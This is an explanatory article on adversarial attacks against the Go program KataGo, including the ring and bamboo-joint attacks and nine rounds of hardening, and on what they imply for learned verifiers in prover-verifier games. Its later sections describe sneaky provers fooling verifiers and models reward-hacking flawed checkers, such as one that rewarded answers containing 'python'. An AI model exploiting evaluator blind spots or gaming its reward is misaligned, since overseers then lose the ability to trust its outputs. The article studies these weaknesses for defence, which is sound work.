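Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that the compute needed to find new attacks limited how many rounds they could run. They suggest looking for faster ways to train varied adversaries, so that a defender could train against many more of them.

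The researchers didn't stop the attack runs at a consistent point, so the attack column isn't a reliable measure of how hard each victim was to beat. They ended the first two runs once the victim was using 1,024 visits, because games against a victim that searches that much are slow. They ended the third when the adversary was winning 75% of its training games at 256 visits. From the sixth round on, they no longer expected to reach high visit counts and planned to give each adversary a roughly fixed amount of training. They made an exception for a9, which they trained longer to find out whether v9 could be beaten.

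The fourth round used a lot of compute, partly because the researchers first trained a4 against a half-trained version of v4. They then moved it to the finished v4 at 64 visits, where it won only 3% of its games and didn't seem to be improving. More practice against the half-trained version raised its win rate to just 5%. Training succeeded when they started a4 against the finished v4 at 4 visits and increased the search from there. The researchers suspect that they could have skipped the half-trained version and saved 420 GPU-days.

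The figure of 238 GPU-days for the first attack is an estimate of what the run should have used. The run actually used 703 because the settings were poorly chosen.

The defence column has similar problems. The first figure includes the 47 GPU-days spent trying to achieve a perfect record. In the sixth and seventh rounds, the researchers accidentally generated games faster than the network could train on them. They let the ninth round run longer because it was the last.

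#### Three rounds that stalled

Progress was especially slow in rounds 5, 6 and 8, and the adversaries from those rounds did badly whenever their victims used 16 visits or more. By those results alone, v5, v6 and v8 would look like the most robust programs in the series.

Tseng and colleagues doubt that v5, v6 and v8 were robust, because the final adversary, a9, beats all nine victims even at 4,096 visits. These three may have been harder to attack, in that an adversary needed longer to find something that worked. But the researchers consider it just as plausible that a5, a6 and a8 each learned a mediocre attack early in training and then only refined it.

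The stalled rounds also weakened the defence, because each victim trains against the adversary from the previous round. Throughout v9's training against a8, its win rate at 300 visits stayed around 97%, so it had little left to learn from that opponent at that level of search. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of the method than nine rounds against strong adversaries would have been. A defender with a much larger budget might do better.

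### Two adversaries trained from outside

The final adversary descended from eight others that had trained against earlier versions of the same victim, and a real attacker might not have access to those versions. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against v9 without using v1 to v8.

The first, the atari adversary, started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary, before it had learned to use rings. It trained against v9 with 1 visit, then 2, and so on up to 512. It could have found any weakness, but it ended up capturing rings, even though v9 had trained against nine different ring adversaries.

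The new adversary made quick progress at first. After about 500 GPU-days of total training, it was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary reached that level against the unhardened KataGo. After 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the compute used to train v9, it won 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits and none at 8,192.

The atari adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, a result that Scientific American mistakenly attributed to a9, the final adversary of the nine rounds. Unlike the atari adversary, a9 can still beat v9 when v9 searches deeply.

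#### The bamboo-joint trick

The atari adversary gets its name from its habit of leaving many of its own stones in atari, where v9 could capture them on the next move. Its attack relies on a common shape called a bamboo joint, which consists of two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-line gap:

```
O . O
O . O
```

If Black plays on one of the two empty points, White plays on the other and connects the two pairs. Strong players like this shape because the opponent normally can't cut it.

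The adversary gets v9 to build a large ring held together by several of these joints, and then slowly surrounds it. The empty points in the joints are among the ring's last liberties. When the adversary plays in a joint, v9 makes the usual reply and connects, which fills one of its own liberties.

Suppose a white ring has five liberties left, two in each of two joints and one elsewhere, and Black has closed off everything around them.

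| Move | White's remaining liberties |
|---|---|
| Starting position | 5 |
| Black plays in the first joint | 4 |
| White connects | 3 |
| Black plays in the second joint | 2 |
| White connects | 1 |
| Black fills the last liberty | 0, and the ring is captured |

White filled two of the five liberties itself. It should have captured one of the black stones in atari instead, which would have given the ring new liberties.

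In one game at 512 visits, the ring had taken shape by move 102, and the adversary spent more than 100 moves enclosing it. At move 217 it began to threaten the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, made its last mistake at move 222, and lost the whole ring on the next move.

#### The stalling adversary

The second outside attack, the stall adversary, started from the finished original ring adversary. It needed only 211 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used for v9, to win 91% of its games at 512 visits, but it won 5% at 4,096 visits.

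This adversary passes on its first few turns, then builds a ring much like the original one. It isn't clear what the passes achieve. When the adversary plays Black and passes on the first move, v9 could pass too, ending the game on an empty board and winning by komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. With that setting off, the attack fails when the adversary plays Black, though the researchers expect they would have found another ring attack if they had trained with the setting off.

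Both outside adversaries used 600 visits per move in these games, slightly more than v9's 512. Extra search helps them, but it doesn't explain why programs that play so badly can beat v9. When the researchers reduced the adversaries' search and left v9 at 512 visits, the stall adversary won as often with 64 visits as it had with 600, and the atari adversary still won 13% of its games with no search at all.

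### Why a failed attack proves little

If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the two outside adversaries, v9 would have looked fairly safe at 4,096 visits. Those adversaries had different starting points, and both levelled off and won 5% of their games or fewer. But a9 wins 59% at the same setting, which shows that a strong attack existed that neither training run had found.

The researchers attribute this partly to path dependence, meaning that the result of a training run depends on where it started and what it encountered along the way. An adversary improves by making small changes to what it already does. If it finds an attack that works fairly well against a victim with little search, most small changes to that attack may make it worse, even if a very different attack would work much better. The atari adversary seems to be an example, since its style of play still resembles that of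 the early checkpoint it developed from.

An adversary's starting point doesn't fully explain whether it will work against deep search. Six of the adversaries trained against hardened programs practised mainly against victims using 512 visits or fewer, but only three still won often when the victims used 4,096.

| Adversary | Started from | Total GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
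| a9 | a8 | 7,337 | 59% |
| continuous | May 2023 ring adversary | 4,476 | 65% |
| big | May 2023 ring adversary | 3,671 | 75% |
| stall | original ring adversary | 2,434 | 5% |
| gift | early checkpoint, before rings | 1,865 | low; drops sharply above 1,024 visits |
| atari | early checkpoint, before rings | 1,401 | 4% |

Both adversaries that started from the early checkpoint failed at high visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that starting from an attack that already works against deep search may steer training away from fragile tricks. But the stall adversary started from such an attack and still failed, which surprised the researchers because they had expected it to find a stronger attack than the atari adversary did.

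They also suggest that the successful adversaries may just have had more training. The table fits that explanation well, since the three that worked used the most compute. But it covers only six runs against three different victims, and the compute figures include training against earlier opponents. The original adversary beat the unhardened KataGo at high visits after 2,223 GPU-days, less than the stall adversary's total, although it had an easier target and trained against much deeper search.

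More training might still help the atari adversary, even though its win rate stalled late in the run after rising fairly steadily. According to Tseng and colleagues, the curve is consistent both with an adversary that will never improve further and with one that is about to improve suddenly. They can't predict how much more compute the adversary would need to win even 10% of its games at 65,536 visits.

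Sudden improvements happened at least twice in this line of research. The researchers had planned to train a7 for 200 million steps. At 190 million its win rate began to climb faster, so they extended the run. If they had planned a slightly shorter run, a7 might have looked like another stalled adversary.

In the discussion under the article by Gleave and colleagues, Gleave recalls that the team considered cancelling the run that produced the original ring attack. After fixing the passing weakness, they had begun to doubt that their method could beat the repaired KataGo. They let the run continue because some of their GPUs were idle, and a few days later the adversary's win rate rose sharply.

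## Did hardening teach KataGo the idea or only the examples?

Hardening stopped the attacks that KataGo trained on, but new adversaries beat the hardened networks, so KataGo may have learned to handle particular rings without learning how rings work. Wang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the core weakness survived the first months of hardening. Tseng and colleagues argue that the best Go programs still fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples in which it matters.

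The argument has five steps:

1. Hardened networks beat the attacks they trained on.
2. New adversaries beat the hardened networks.
3. Most of the new attacks again capture rings.
4. To a person, these ring attacks are all one idea.
5. So training fitted the examples and did not teach the general rule.

The first four steps are roughly right, though some give less support than they seem to, and the fifth claims a bit too much.

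A commenter under the article by Gleave and colleagues gives an example of knowing a general rule in Go. When two groups are racing to capture each other, one with 23 liberties and the other with 22, a person counts the liberties and knows that the group with more wins. They don't need to read 23 moves ahead, because they apply the rule much as a mathematician applies a theorem. The commenter suspects that Go programs may only seem to know such theorems.

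For rings, the rule is to count each liberty only once. If Wu is right about the shortcut, the network counts the same liberties again each time it goes around the ring. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* points out that recording which points have already been counted would correct this, but would take more memory.

A network that learned to keep such a record could count the liberties of a ring of any size, anywhere on the board, while one that learned only the examples would correct its estimates for rings like those in its training games but still misjudge others.

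### What beating an old adversary shows

The hardened networks beat the old attacks, though they still lose occasionally, more often when they search very little. But a network can beat an adversary without understanding rings. An experienced Go player commenting under the article by Gleave and colleagues noticed that the original adversary often blunders even after it reaches a winning position. It still wins because it has learned how KataGo tends to reply. A network that merely prefers different moves might therefore save its ring without detecting the danger.

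Accidents probably don't explain most of the improvement, though. Two months after KataGo began training on ring positions, Wu reported in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the policy and value heads' predictions had shifted dramatically for many of these positions and were still improving with each new network. So hardening changed how the network evaluated rings as well as which moves it played. Wu added that some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

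### How new the new adversaries were

Tseng and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their preprint that no defence withstood "freshly trained adversaries". In the abstract of the 2025 published version, they changed this to "adaptive attacks". The new wording is more accurate because none of the adversaries that beat a hardened network started from random weights. Most started from a finished ring attack.

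An adversary's existing ability to build rings affects the resources an attack requires, but it matters less for the question of what KataGo learned. If KataGo had learned to judge any ring correctly, that ability would help the adversary little.

Some of the wins also disappear when KataGo searches more. The gift, atari and stall adversaries usually win at 512 visits but rarely at 4,096, so users can avoid many of these losses by raising the visit count. This improvement is weaker evidence about what the network learned, because a network that needs thousands of visits to detect a threat still misjudges it before searching. Three ring adversaries (continuous, big and a9) still won many games at 65,536 visits, so the evidence against the hardened networks isn't limited to shallow search.

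### Fourteen ring attacks out of fifteen

Wang, Tseng and their colleagues trained fifteen adversaries against hardened networks, including all nine from the repeated rounds. All of them capture rings except the gift adversary.

Thirteen of the fourteen started from the original ring adversary or one of its descendants, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that rings are still KataGo's main weakness. Further training of an adversary that already wins with rings will probably produce another ring attack. Only the gift and atari adversaries started from a checkpoint that hadn't yet learned to use rings, and only one of them developed a ring attack. Both started from the same checkpoint, so even these two runs weren't fully independent.

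Wu raised a different objection in an online discussion of the results. He argued that the kind of ring an adversary ends up using means little, because there are far too many kinds and an adversary finds, more or less by chance, one or two combinations that work. It then sticks to them because nothing in its training rewards it for finding others.

If Wu is right, the changes from one adversary to the next are weak evidence about which attacks hardening blocked. For example, Tseng and colleagues suspect that hardening left the continuous adversary few alternatives, but its training may just have converged on the first pattern that worked.

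But Wu's objection doesn't show that the hardened networks learned the idea. He says that what they learn about ordinary capturing races doesn't carry over well enough to rings, so they still make many errors, even in positions that people find simple. This is close to the original argument's conclusion, but it doesn't depend on which rings the adversaries happened to use.

### One idea to a person

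Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can find the right defence to their attacks virtually every time. Against most of the ring attacks, the amateur only has to capture the encircled group, which has few liberties and cannot escape.

This is the researchers' judgement of the positions, not a success rate measured with amateurs, and it assumes that the amateur takes over at the right moment. But Gleave told Scientific American that the team had itself beaten the adversaries "fairly easily", which involves playing the whole game. Tseng and colleagues add that someone who knows how to beat one of the ring attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

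Pelrine, who had carried out the original attack by hand, also tried to copy the later ones. He studied the game records and then played the December 2023 network without a computer's help. The results varied a lot:

| Attack copied | KataGo's visits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| big | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |
| continuous | 512 | won once, after more than 20 attempts |
| gift | 1 | won without much difficulty |
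| gift | 256 and 512 | failed every time |

The big attack mostly required a larger ring. Pelrine had to keep the group inside the ring big, but not so big that KataGo invaded the group or connected the ring to other stones.

The continuous attack was much more delicate, and copying the adversary's distinctive pattern wasn't enough to make it work. In the game Pelrine won, his final threat against the ring also had another natural purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to examine the move's effect on the ring. KataGo chose the same losing reply with 4,096 visits. The adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat, so Pelrine may have missed part of how its attack works.

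With rings, an attacker mainly has to keep KataGo from searching the area. For the gift attack, KataGo has to search the area enough to favor giving away the two stones, but not enough to find out what happens next. Pelrine couldn't manage that balance once KataGo searched at all deeply.

Pelrine played both ring attacks against the same network. He saw them as variants of one idea, but the network was much easier to beat with one than with the other, even when it used eight times as much search. We would expect this if the network had learned about some rings and not others. However, the evidence comes from one player and a few dozen games at most, and he may have improved with practice.

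One can still reasonably object to calling the variants "one idea". Wu points out that even professionals who have studied races to capture all their lives find many of them difficult. Nobody has a simple rule that gives the right result in every fight over a ring.

The enormous number of possible fights explains why training on examples leaves gaps, but people don't have to master them all to avoid the trap. They only need to know that the ring can die, and to save it while that is still easy.

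### More than the examples, less than the rule

The best evidence that hardening taught KataGo something general comes from games between programs that had never trained against each other. Tseng and colleagues played the continuous adversary against the networks from their nine rounds of hardening. The networks got steadily better at beating it from v0 to v4, then stopped improving. The adversary won 5% of its games against v9.

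The continuous adversary had trained against KataGo's official networks, so it may have lost some games because the replies were unfamiliar. That could explain a low win rate overall, but it doesn't easily explain a steady decline in that rate from v0 to v4, since v0 wasn't hardened against rings. Practice against the first few ring adversaries seems to have helped the networks against a kind of ring they hadn't trained on.

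KataGo also learned to handle the positions added in February 2024 faster than the first ones, perhaps because it had already learned something useful about rings. But the newer network also had a better design, and the continuous adversary's near-identical patterns may have been easier to learn.

*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, adds that finding the new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. For the adversaries that beat KataGo at deep search, that is true if you count all the training since the first attack, but not if you count only the extra training, since the big adversary needed just 293 more GPU-days.

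The stall adversary is the clearest sign of how limited the improvement was. Tseng and colleagues compared attacks by overlaying many boards at the moment of capture, rotated so that the rings lined up. The stall adversary's rings mostly formed a six-by-six square and looked a lot like the original adversary's. v9's training data still included games against the original adversary, yet at 512 visits it lost 91% of its games to the stall adversary.

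The comparison is imperfect because these maps show where the stones were but not how many liberties each group had, and the stall adversary's opening passes may have changed the rest of the position. With 4,096 visits, v9 nearly always won.

KataGo's remaining weakness may come from too little variety in its training data rather than too little data. Ring positions made up only a few tenths of a percent of the starting positions in its official training. About 14% of its games there start from custom positions of all kinds, and such positions did eventually correct its play in the Flying Dagger opening. But in the nine rounds of hardening, 18% of games were against ring adversaries, and that didn't solve the problem either. Those games came from just nine opponents, each with its own habits.

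Hardening seems to have taught KataGo something that carries over to some unfamiliar rings, but it did not teach a rule that covers all of them.

### What the next attack should cost

In 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with "one or two bugs" that more training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone could always train another adversary, however many the developers fixed.

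Commenters on the article by Gleave and colleagues disagreed along similar lines. One thought that new training would almost certainly solve the ring problem, and called the attack "a curiosity at best". Another replied that if no further weaknesses turned up, it might just be because nobody had a reason to look. This second commenter doubted that the first would bet at 1,000 to 1 against finding more after 50 researcher-years of work. Within a year, and with far less work than that, Tseng and colleagues had found new ring attacks and the superko trap.

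Those results rule out the most optimistic view, but two explanations remain. Coverage may be incomplete, with each round of training protecting KataGo against a good share of the remaining kinds of ring. New attacks should then become steadily harder to find. Or generalisation may have failed, with each round protecting only against rings very similar to the ones in training. In that case, each new attack should be about as hard to find as the last for a very long time.

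A simple model shows how different these predictions are. Suppose an attacker tries kinds of ring at random, and each round of hardening closes off a fraction *f* of the kinds that still work. After eight more rounds, the expected cost of finding an attack has grown by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^{8}}$$

| Share of remaining kinds that each round closes | Cost of the ninth attack compared with the first |
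|---|---|
| one half | 256 times |
| one tenth | 2.3 times |
| one in 59,049 | almost exactly the same |

Across the nine rounds, the last attack took about four times as much compute as the first. This ratio is only a rough guide, because real adversaries don't search at random and the researchers deliberately trained the last one for longer. It suggests that hardening probably didn't close half the remaining gaps each round, but it isn't precise enough to show whether hardening made slow progress or none.

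The atari adversary allows a better comparison because it shares its first 164 GPU-days of training with the original ring adversary. It learned to beat v9 at 256 visits sooner than the original learned to beat the unhardened network, but unlike the original, it rarely won at 4,096 visits. So nine rounds of hardening did not increase the training this adversary needed to win at shallow search, but they made KataGo much harder for it to beat at deep search.

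Neither reading predicts that pattern well. Perhaps v9 still misjudges an unfamiliar ring from a distance but detects the danger somewhat earlier than before, so that a deep search can find it in time. The success of a9 at deep search shows that this protection also has gaps. A cleaner test would train adversaries from the same checkpoint against each of the nine hardened networks and measure the compute each one needs to reach the same win rate.

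A third possibility is that the networks are too small. A commenter under the article by Gleave and colleagues made a very speculative estimate, from a rough analogy with image classifiers, that Go programs might need about a thousand times as many parameters to remove most such weaknesses. KataGo's December 2023 and May 2024 networks have about 26 million. If the estimate is right, better examples would have limited benefit until the networks grow.

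### A target that keeps moving

The researchers froze each network while an adversary trained against it. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that a system which keeps training larger replacements would become mostly immune to old exploits and would change too quickly for anyone to find new ones. The commenter worried that this would favour AI systems outside human control over the fixed, well-tested ones that people rely on.

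KataGo is a useful test because the project keeps training and publishing new networks. The continuous adversary trained against successive releases until December 2023. According to Tseng and colleagues, it kept working against newer networks for about another 970 million training steps. Ordinary retraining had not made KataGo immune, and the adversary's win rate fell sharply only after Wu added positions from its attack to KataGo's training.

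Targeted retraining stopped the attack, but Wu could do it because the researchers had told him about the attack, which a hostile attacker wouldn't do. A retrained system may also still be beatable. KataGo's training used about 8,000 GPU-days between the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, and the big adversary needed less than 4% of that to beat the newer one. However, an attacker needs access to a reasonably recent version, which KataGo's developers provide but a company might not.

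The commenter who raised the objection also doubted that patching exploits one at a time would protect a fixed system. The same approach fails in computer security, because a defender who finds the "circle exploit" may still miss a square or triangle exploit.

Another commenter made a milder case for retraining, which concerned learned evaluators that grade another AI system while it trains. If that system learns to fool the evaluator, people can correct the evaluator and continue, so the weakness only means they have to correct it more often.

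Gleave agreed that this works in the simplest case, where people can recognise each failure. At worst, he wrote, the system would keep moving from one exploit to the next, making it useless but probably not very dangerous. But he thought the number of corrections needed could be a serious problem. He thought solving the underlying weakness might change how that number grows, for example from exponentially to linearly.

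The earlier example of a race to capture had ten features, with three possibilities for each. A network that could learn each possibility separately would have 30 things to learn, instead of 59,049 combinations.

Gleave also pointed out that corrections stop working when a task is too complex for people to judge. Go doesn't have that problem, because every successful attack shows up in the final score.

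### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any one attack takes little compute. Such a collection is hard to produce because finding attacks takes far more compute, and each run produces only one adversary that plays in a narrow range of ways. A commenter on the article by Gleave and colleagues had already suggested that the search should return a list of distinct exploits.

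Latent adversarial training is a proposed way to generate attacks with less computation. The attacker directly changes the numbers the network computes internally, and the network trains to give good answers despite those changes. This avoids a long search for moves that lead the network into a mistake. The risk in Go is that some of these changes might not correspond to any position that could arise on a board, so the network could train on problems it will never face.

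*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another approach, MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search, rather than a trained adversary, to find situations that a trained player handles badly. This kind of search keeps a collection of different solutions instead of only the best one. The work presents MADRID as faster and more general than the KataGo attack, which relied on computationally intensive tree search.

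In Go, a method like this might find many positions that KataGo misjudges without finding a way to steer a game into them. That would make it a weak attack, but it could still help a defender. Wu's hardening starts training games from chosen positions, so it needs varied positions but not an adversary that can reach them.

Other proposals would change self-play itself. In one method, PSRO, the program keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly trains a new one to do well against a mixture of the others. Practising against a mixture should make the program less likely to get stuck in a cycle, as self-play can in rock-paper-scissors. Tseng and colleagues hope that such methods might find strategies like the ring attack and remove the weaknesses they exploit without anyone pointing them out.

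PSRO still has to find those strategies, which takes the most compute. If every member of the population misjudges rings, a new member may need a long search to learn to attack them.

DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium, doesn't maintain a population in this way. It learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10<sup>175</sup> times as large as Go's. So its method can work in very large games, but success at Stratego doesn't show that it would remove the ring weakness.

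The last proposal is to let the victim change while an attacker is still learning to beat it. A program that detected the same strange strategy in many games could start training against it before the attacker had perfected it. This could help an online service, where the attacker has to play against the operator's copy. It wouldn't help much with a program like KataGo, because anyone can download a network and train against it in private. It also may not stop a person who has already learned the attack, since they may need only one game.

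Since 2024, one published test on Go has examined a different remedy, the hybrid network from Ju and colleagues, but only against the original ring adversary. They leave tests against other adversarial strategies to future research.

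## Is a verifier of arguments like a Go evaluator?

AI models can write proofs, programs and plans that people struggle to check. One proposed remedy is to have the model (the prover) argue for its answer and to train a second model (the verifier) to judge the argument. A verifier trained from examples is a learned evaluator, like KataGo's value head, so the Go results give some reason to worry about it. How much reason depends on how similar the verifier and the value head are.

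### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the two models as players in a game. The idea comes from complexity theory, where an interactive proof is a dialogue between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

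Each problem in the game has a yes-or-no answer. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. Their rewards align when the correct answer is yes but conflict when it is no, so the verifier should learn to rely only on what it can check for itself.

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a 10×10 image contained a blue plus sign, but it could process only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign when there was one, and the verifier accepted. Otherwise, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

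The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, the game reaches equilibrium exactly when the verification method is complete and sound. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would use anything it revealed. If both choose at once, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

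A verifier that commits first is in the same position as a frozen Go program with an adversary training against it. Anil and colleagues also tested their verifiers this way, freezing each one and then either continuing to train the prover or adjusting its messages directly to make the verifier answer yes. On the image task, the verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were correct, was 1.0 in the first test and 0.99 in the second. A verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover had a precision of zero in both. These problems were very small, though, and Anil and colleagues note that the verifier might still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

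In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to language models solving school maths problems. The prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The verifier is a smaller model, partly because it stands in for a person. If a weak model can check a solution, a person may find it easier to check too.

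Neural networks can't be perfectly sound, so Kirchner and colleagues aim for a verifier that makes few mistakes on sneaky solutions from the same kind of model, produced with a limited amount of optimisation. An outside attacker could use a different kind of model or more optimisation.

### The inference from Go

The two settings match up fairly well:

| Go | Arguments |
|---|---|
| value head | verifier |
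| adversary | dishonest prover |
| doomed ring that looks safe | false argument that looks correct |
| lost game | accepted false argument |
| training on positions from known attacks | training on known false arguments |
| new adversary trained against the hardened network | new prover trained against the hardened verifier |

A prover can be "dishonest" without intending to deceive. If a developer trains a model on a verifier's scores, the training reinforces any argument that scores well, including false ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term "silent false positive" for an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts. Training can exploit these errors through repeated feedback alone, without access to the verifier's code, just as the Go adversaries didn't need KataGo's weights.

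The inference from Go to verifiers then goes like this:

1. A Go evaluator and a learned verifier are both functions fitted to examples.
2. Both become targets of optimisation.
3. False arguments are at least as varied as ring positions.
4. Training corrects only the errors that its examples contain.
5. So a hardened verifier will reject the false arguments it trained on, but a newly trained prover will find others that it accepts.

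A verifier of arguments and a Go evaluator are both trained on examples, by definition. It is also hard to avoid optimising against the verifier, since people mostly want verifiers to train other models or to choose among those models' answers.

The claim about variety is plausible. An argument can go wrong at any step, through bad logic, a false premise or a word that changes meaning halfway, and each mistake can take many forms. But variety is a problem only if the verifier has to learn each form separately. Someone who understands why dividing by zero is forbidden can spot it in an unfamiliar proof.

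The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training corrects only the errors that come up during it. This is too strong even for Go, because KataGo's adversarial training also helped it against some unfamiliar rings of stones. A more defensible claim is that a wrong rule can survive training if it rarely gives a wrong answer there, as KataGo's shortcut for rings probably did.

Verifiers could have shortcuts like this too. Suppose a verifier checks whether each step looks like the steps in good solutions. That would work well on honest attempts, where muddled writing and muddled reasoning tend to go together, but a prover could learn to write false steps in the right style. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a similar case. Researchers trained a model against a grader that scored individual reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain in the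 model's score disappeared when they rephrased its answers.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts only 0.1% of random false arguments. On an ordinary test it would look excellent. But if a prover submits 1,000 independent false arguments, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

With 5,000 tries, the probability is over 99%. A language model can easily produce that many arguments, so a low error rate isn't much protection when one accepted falsehood is enough to do harm.

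The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If all the verifier's errors concerned one question in a thousand, a prover could submit false arguments about the other questions forever without success. But once one false argument gets through, a prover that learns can stop guessing at random and produce variations on that argument, as the Go adversaries did after they found a ring that worked.

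The effect of an error on training also depends more on whether a model can learn to trigger it than on how often it occurs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the checker gave the wrong reward on 40% of the questions. The model still scored 72% on a set of maths problems, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues built a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this error and answered 0.6% of arithmetic tasks correctly, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

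*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, therefore also requires that a verifier used as a reward have no region of wrong scores that a search can reach. Tests overstate a verifier's value for training if they use answers that nobody optimised to score highly on it. KataGo's record in ordinary games was misleading in the same way.

### Reasons to expect verifiers to do better

Unlike KataGo, which has to choose a move on every turn, a verifier can decline to judge. In the discussion under his and his colleagues' 2023 article, Gleave suggested that a verifier might answer "I don't know" whenever an argument looked like an attack. He thought this was still hard but plausibly a fair bit easier than judging every attack correctly. It would only work if the verifier could detect that something was wrong, which KataGo usually couldn't do until it was about to lose its ring.

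A second model could also help the verifier by pointing out suspicious steps, since confirming a mistake is often easier than finding it. But this critic may have the same blind spots as the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Separately trained Go programs also shared the ring weakness.

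Tools are more promising when they don't depend on the verifier's own judgement. KataGo's search is a tool of sorts but relies on the network that misjudges the rings. If a verifier runs a program or uses a calculator, the result doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds. The verifier still has to decide what to compute and whether the result settles the question.

Another difference is that developers usually reward provers for being right as well as convincing, whereas the Go adversaries only had to win. Kirchner and colleagues require that in the helpful role, any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one, however convincing. For example, an incorrect solution could earn 0 and a correct one 1 plus the verifier's score (between 0 and 1), so the prover would gain nothing by convincing the verifier of an incorrect solution.

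However, this needs problems with known answers, and people most need a verifier for other problems. It also doesn't stop someone else from training a prover purely to deceive. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) deliberately makes the sneaky side's job easier. One model solves the problem, and a separate "translator" turns the solution into an argument that the verifier can check. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it can avoid accidentally arguing for the truth without having to solve the problem.

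Developers can also retrain the verifier alongside the prover, as Kirchner and colleagues do in rounds, training each verifier on a mixture of solutions from earlier provers. This is less different from Go than it seems, because Tseng and colleagues also alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, and *Beyond the Board* reports that new adversaries still beat the defences. A verifier in use is also frozen between updates, which gives an attacker a fixed target. The theorems about equilibrium don't guarantee that a trained verifier will be robust, because they describe idealised players, and real training finds an equilibrium only approximately, if at all.

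Finally, language models are far larger than KataGo's networks and have learned from much more varied data. KataGo had to learn about rings from the results of its games, whereas a language model that has read millions of arguments may already have a concept of, for example, a circular argument. A few examples might then be enough to teach it to look for one.

Size alone does not make a verifier hard to fool, though. Llama-3-70B, an open language model from 2024, has about 2,700 times as many parameters as the KataGo networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked. Gupta and Joshi report that it wrongly accepted about 81% of answers that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, accepted 6%. Both models are old now, but Gupta and Joshi also conclude that larger judges are not reliably safer.

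### Reasons to expect them to do worse

Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner. KataGo can play out a doubtful position millions of times, and the score at the end shows whether its estimate was right. Most arguments in ordinary language can't be checked this way. If a verifier accepts a false argument about the likely effects of a new law, years may pass before anyone finds out, and people may still disagree about what caused the result.

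Every game KataGo loses to a ring attack comes with a correct label, which Wu could use for training with almost no extra work, but a developer hardening a verifier first has to establish which of the accepted arguments were false. Even in mathematics, these labels can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgements on individual reasoning steps.

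The prover also has more freedom than a Go adversary, which has to get KataGo to build a ring. In the simplest form of the prover-verifier game, the prover writes the whole argument and the verifier only reads it.

The balance of ability also differs. KataGo lost to programs that were much worse at Go, whereas a verifier is often weaker than its prover by design. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. The stronger model wasn't trying to fool the verifier, so its mistakes were presumably just harder to spot.

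A developer can make a verifier stricter, but it will then also reject more true arguments. At the extreme, a verifier that rejects every argument is perfectly sound but useless. Go has no such fundamental trade-off.

Gupta and Joshi give figures for a lenient verifier and a strict one. (They come from different tests, so the comparison is rough.)

| Verifier | False answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | *J* |
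|---|---|---|---|
| a language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last column, *J*, is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the errors were random, a model training against the verifier would learn at roughly *J* times the normal speed, so these two verifiers would be about equally useful. But when a model can learn to trigger the errors, false acceptances are more dangerous than false rejections. This gives developers a reason to prefer the strict verifier, even though it rejects two in five correct answers.

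Those losses may fall mostly on hard problems, where people most want a verifier because they can check easy answers themselves. Another verifier in the survey rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems, but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

### Proof checkers that don't learn

The inference from Go assumes a verifier that was fitted to examples, so it doesn't apply in the same way to exact proof checkers. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics formally, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. Nobody fitted the kernel to examples. However long a prover searches, it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug.

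The remaining question is whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally adds the condition "less than 2". No number is both greater and less than 2, so the statement is trivially true. Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of it, but the original question will still be open.

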